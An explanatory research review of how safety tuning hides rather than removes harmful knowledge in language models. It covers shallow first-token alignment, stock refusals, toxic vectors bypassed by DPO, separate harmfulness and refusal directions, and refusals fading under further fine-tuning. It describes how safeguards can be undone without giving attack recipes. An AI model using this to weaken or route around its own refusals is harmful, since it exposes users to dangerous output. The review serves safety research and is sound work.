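Safety tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests, whereas unlearning aims to remove the knowledge it needs to answer them. Developers train the model to imitate good refusals, or they ask people to choose between pairs of replies and reward the model for producing the kind they prefer. The model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones so that it can refuse a request for a poison but still explain how a medicine works. Safety tuning therefore rewards it for recognising harm, but not for losing the knowledge it would need to comply.

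### What the reward formula leaves in place

Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the copy saved before this stage of training. For a prompt x, they maximise

average of r(x,y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(x,y) is the reward for reply y, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

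π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting the result turns the objective into

β·ln Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses the same formula to study faulty reward models and notes that a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the pretrained one.

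Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.2 and refuses otherwise, and the harmful reply's reward is 5 lower than the refusal's. With β = 1, the harmful reply's weight becomes 0.2·e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00135 while the refusal's stays at 0.8, so the probability of a harmful reply falls to about 0.0017.

| β | Probability of the harmful reply after tuning |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.17% |
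| 0.5 | 0.0011% |

The probability never reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

The formula has no term for the model's internal knowledge. Suppose the 0.2 was made up of 0.15 for a procedure that works and 0.05 for one that doesn't, and both lose the same reward. Tuning multiplies both by the same factor, so the working procedure stays three times as likely as the other. When the ideal tuned model does comply, which is rare, its answer is as likely to work as it was before tuning. Making the two procedures equally likely would lower the objective by only 0.0002 units of reward. The objective therefore provides almost no incentive to keep or remove the knowledge, though training could still destroy it as a side effect.

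*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also concludes that safety training makes harmful output less likely without removing the capability to produce it, although it infers this mainly from studies of reasoning. The formula describes an ideal end point, so researchers have to measure where changes occur in real training.

### The first words of the answer

A model can look safe after a very small change. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to base models, which had no safety tuning, and started each reply with the first words of a refusal. The table shows how often the replies were harmful.

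| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety tuning only needs to make the opening words likely. The tuned models did use stock openings; Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

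Qi and colleagues then measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base models' predictions along harmful answers that another model had written. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so part of the remaining difference is style.

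*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) explains the pattern using the same objective, with harm as a negative reward. The paper measures how much each token changes the expected harm of the finished reply. Suppose a reply has a 20% chance of being harmful, so the variance of harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose also that the first token raises that chance to 90% in a fifth of cases and lowers it to 2.5% in the rest. The average squared change is then 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.175² = 0.1225, so the first token accounts for 77% of the variance and later tokens account for the other 23%.

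Young proved that the gradient from a position is at most proportional to the square root of that position's contribution. If the opening determines whether the reply is harmful, later positions contribute nothing and get no gradient from the harm term. The formula for π* likewise implies that when the reward depends only on the opening, tuning changes the probability of each opening but keeps the reference model's probabilities for everything after it.

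The theorem is less conclusive for real networks. The harmfulness of an answer often depends on details that come late in it. Young's analysis of the optimum also treats each position separately, but a transformer's positions share weights, so a gradient from the first token can change later predictions too.

Imitation and preference training also concentrate on the opening of a reply for another reason. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, studied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts much of the rest. Supervised training pushes on a token of probability p with strength 1 − p, so it pushes only weakly on the later tokens. The proof assumes that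 p comes close to 1, but in two Llama models it levelled off at around 0.5, which weakens the push without removing it.

The training data may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred replies from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens.

Training can also change later parts of the answer. Qi, Panda and their co-authors added examples in which a reply starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal, which made the tuned model diverge more from the base model at later tokens. Young proposes penalizing the model whenever it fails to turn back from such a start. At the optimum, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model would turn back 1% of the time and the added amount is 5, the tuned model does so 60% of the time.

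In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the conversation and then commits to a decision. Training causes a divergence that is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. This fits Young's account because the tokens that settle the outcome now come later. But all three methods change when the model refuses, and none requires it to lose the knowledge behind a harmful answer.

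### Refusals as fixed strings

A model can learn to refuse a request without using much of its meaning. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening for replies to ordinary instructions appeared in about 1% of them.

They then trained models to answer harmful prompts with a stock refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a safe reply written for each prompt. The models learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, in about 100 steps. These two targets also produced similarly large gradients on the readout (58.6 and 54.4), compared with 7.3 for the tailored replies. So the tailored replies were already close to what the model would produce, while the stock refusal was almost as far from it as an arbitrary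 sentence.

Tailored refusals also held up better under further fine-tuning. A Mistral model gave harmful replies 24% of the time after safety training with stock refusals and 11% after training with tailored ones. Further fine-tuning raised these rates to 87% and 70%. Zhang and colleagues describe this fine-tuning as benign, so it's unlikely to have taught the model the harmful content. Most of that content must have survived the safety training.

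### Toxic vectors that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the suppressed behaviour in the weights. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an early language model, less toxic. Part of each transformer layer, called the MLP, computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ·x)·vᵢ,

where x holds the current activations, σ is a nonlinearity, and kᵢ and vᵢ are lists of weights. Each vᵢ makes certain words more likely, and kᵢ determines how strongly the input triggers it. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect toxic comments, then found the 128 vectors vᵢ that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Many of them promoted insults and swear words.

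Training on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. But every set of weights, including the toxic kᵢ and vᵢ, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Small changes throughout the network had shifted x so that it triggered the toxic vectors less. Lee and colleagues conclude that the capability was "not removed, but rather bypassed". In the two-slot example, the toxic vector corresponds to the stored b and its trigger to the readout weight w, although the trigger, unlike w, did not fall to zero.

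A follow-up study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), showed that this explanation is incomplete. In several models, the study set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, so most of the effect came from elsewhere in the network. The result changes the explanation of how the model avoids toxic words, but the toxic vectors still remained.

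Refusal may be more concentrated. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that attributes safety tuning in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another in which as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect. Swearing also takes much less knowledge than explaining a dangerous procedure, so the toxicity results may not apply to such procedures.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

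If a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply, its recognition of harm must be at least partly separate from its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at two points in a prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

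To check that the two directions have different effects, the researchers added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence, because a direction that only promotes negative words would also produce "No", and the researchers themselves describe the refusal direction as a shallow signal that makes refusal words more likely.

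*HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers, especially the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the same structure appears in five model families.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used saved copies of the open model OLMo-3 to trace when three directions that separate moral from neutral text form. The directions settled during pretraining, as their cosine similarity to the final pretrained version rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later preference and reward training left them there. Other studies also found that reward training changes representations only slightly. A linear probe identified moral content with 100% accuracy throughout.

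By contrast, the refusal direction of the tuned model had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model, so post-training built it largely from scratch. To see what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the moral representation between matched requests. Moral judgements changed more as he swapped more directions, but the effect on refusal did not grow beyond that of swapping a single direction for harm. This test covered one model and 42 pairs of requests, and in Llama refusal seemed to depend on moral content more broadly. The probe also scored perfectly, which means the task was too easy to reveal a partial loss.

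A model can also still recognize harmful requests after it has stopped refusing them. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three models that complied with at least 97% of harmful coding requests after further training. Linear probes on the models' late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97, about as well as before that training. But the researchers trained a new probe for each model, and the two kinds of request may differ in vocabulary, so some of that score could come from the wording alone.

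*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable account of how models recognise harmful requests. Its causal tests suggest that models often reject these requests through shallow mechanisms, without deep reasoning. Either way, recognising that a request is dangerous takes less knowledge than answering it, so these studies don't show how much of the answer remains in the model.

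### Different histories behind the same refusals

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, looked for hazardous content more directly, in models that refused almost everything. They used two copies of each of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. They gave one copy only safety training, on 1,000 examples. They first trained the other to give harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts, then gave it the same safety training. They ran each pair three times.

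The researchers then read words out of each model's activations as it answered 800 harmful prompts, 100 for each of eight kinds of hazard. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, on average over ordinary text. The lens uses this estimate to translate a middle layer's activations into the last layer's format, and the model's own readout then scores every word. The researchers kept the top 20 words at four points in each answer.

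Another language model labeled whether each word was a concrete hazard relevant to the prompt, and whether it named a harmful goal or means, a warning, or a safety measure. The model had no information about which training history the word came from. The main count included only words for harmful goals or means. A person checked 110 words that the model had labeled as explicit hazards and agreed on 107.

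Finally, the researchers gave both copies the same further training on harmful examples. The table shows averages over the three runs. In each pair, the first value is for the copy that had only safety training. The word gap is how many more hazardous words per list of 20 appear in the copy with the harmful history, averaged over the middle and later layers.

| Model | Harmful compliance at the start | Word gap | Compliance a fifth of the way through | Compliance at the end |
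|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.2% and 0.4% | 0.07 | 18.5% and 25.4% | 26.7% and 29.6% |
| 4B | 0.2% and 0.0% | 0.106 | 32.9% and 44.8% | 40.7% and 41.0% |
| 7B | 0.1% and 0.0% | 0.07 | 43.3% and 47.3% | 45.8% and 51.5% |

The two copies were almost indistinguishable at the start, but the one with the harmful history regressed faster. The difference was clearest at 4B, where the gap was 12 points early on and had nearly closed by the end. At 7B, the early gap was 4 points, which was smaller than the variation between runs.

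The word gaps are small. A gap of 0.106 means about one extra hazardous word in every nine or ten lists, and the peak at 4B, near the middle of the network, was only 0.255. The gap also varied by hazard. At 7B, it was 0.149 for self-harm but negative for cyberattacks and identity-based abuse.

The choice of lens matters too. In one run per size, Yang and colleagues compared three ways of reading the words:

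| Readout | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each copy | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| The model's final readout applied directly | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| One Jacobian lens, fitted to the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |

The effect at 0.5B disappears with the simplest readout. The difference may still exist, because the final readout tends to underestimate what earlier layers hold. The last row shows that the gap doesn't come from fitting a separate lens to each copy.

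There are other possible explanations. The researchers read each copy's activations on its own answers, so a copy that discussed the hazard more while refusing could have more hazardous words in its activations. They don't describe a third copy given the same amount of harmless extra training, which would show whether the harmful content itself was responsible. The safety training also took only about 16 steps at the reported batch sizes, compared with about 250 for the harmful training before it, so it isn't surprising that traces survived.

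The experiment covers only small models and supervised fine-tuning. It is fairly good evidence that models with different training histories can refuse at equal rates. It is much weaker evidence about dangerous ability, because a model can have the word "phishing" available internally without being able to plan an attack, and may need the same word to recognise one.

### A pull back towards pretraining

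*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a more general reason why tuning may not last. A language model can compress text, because text to which it assigns high probability takes fewer bits to encode. The paper reports that when further training disturbs a model, its compression of each dataset changes inversely with the dataset's size. If the change were exactly inversely proportional to size, the fit to a tuning set a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data would change a thousand times as much. The model would then lose what it learned in tuning long before what it learned in pretraining.

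The paper calls this elasticity and finds that it grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. "Resist" here describes how the model's fit to data changes, not a motive. The theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers didn't test it throughout pretraining and tuning. Yang and colleagues found word gaps that didn't grow steadily with model size, but those gaps reflect traces of harmful fine-tuning, so they aren't a test of elasticity. The two studies share some authors.

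### When hiding is enough

Removing all knowledge of harm could make a model less safe. A model that knows nothing about poisons may not notice when a request for household chemicals is a request for a poison. A model that still recognizes harm can also support a safeguard that doesn't rely on refusal. The study that separated harmfulness from refusal used the activations at the end of the instruction to detect harmful requests. In Qwen2, this detector reached 75% accuracy on harmful requests phrased persuasively, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to screen requests.

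Harmful knowledge also has legitimate uses. Toxicologists, security engineers and content moderators need detailed answers about dangerous things. Yang and colleagues similarly compare a capable model to a human expert who understands a hazard and acts safely.

The need to recognise dangerous subjects justifies keeping less knowledge than it first seems to. In OLMo-3, refusal depended mainly on a single direction for harm. The models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text could still tell medical tokens from others. A model can therefore sometimes recognise a dangerous subject without knowing its details, and the case for keeping full procedures depends mostly on their legitimate uses.

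Hiding harmful knowledge can be enough when people can reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. In the worked example, a service that received a million harmful requests would give about 1,700 harmful replies. A separate filter that caught 99% of those would leave about 17, which may still be too many for the most dangerous knowledge. The developer can also watch for misuse, limit accounts, correct the model later and give vetted specialists more access. These measures don't require removing the knowledge from the model, but they do require keeping the weights secure.

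Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without giving them the weights. Because the company runs the training, it can add its own loss to the customer's. Tian and colleagues designed a loss to keep the model's first-token predictions on a few trusted harmful prompts close to the original model's, and to train the model on complete refusals. Compared with undefended fine-tuning on harmful data, this lowered harmful compliance by 72 percentage points on average, and the model wrongly refused only 2.7% of harmless test requests. The model still had the harmful knowledge, and the protection worked because the customer couldn't remove the added loss.

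Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further or run it without the filters, and the developer can't recall the copies. Refusals that fade under ordinary fine-tuning are therefore poor protection for knowledge that could cause serious harm. That knowledge needs to be missing from the weights, so data filtering and erasure matter much more for open models than for hosted ones.
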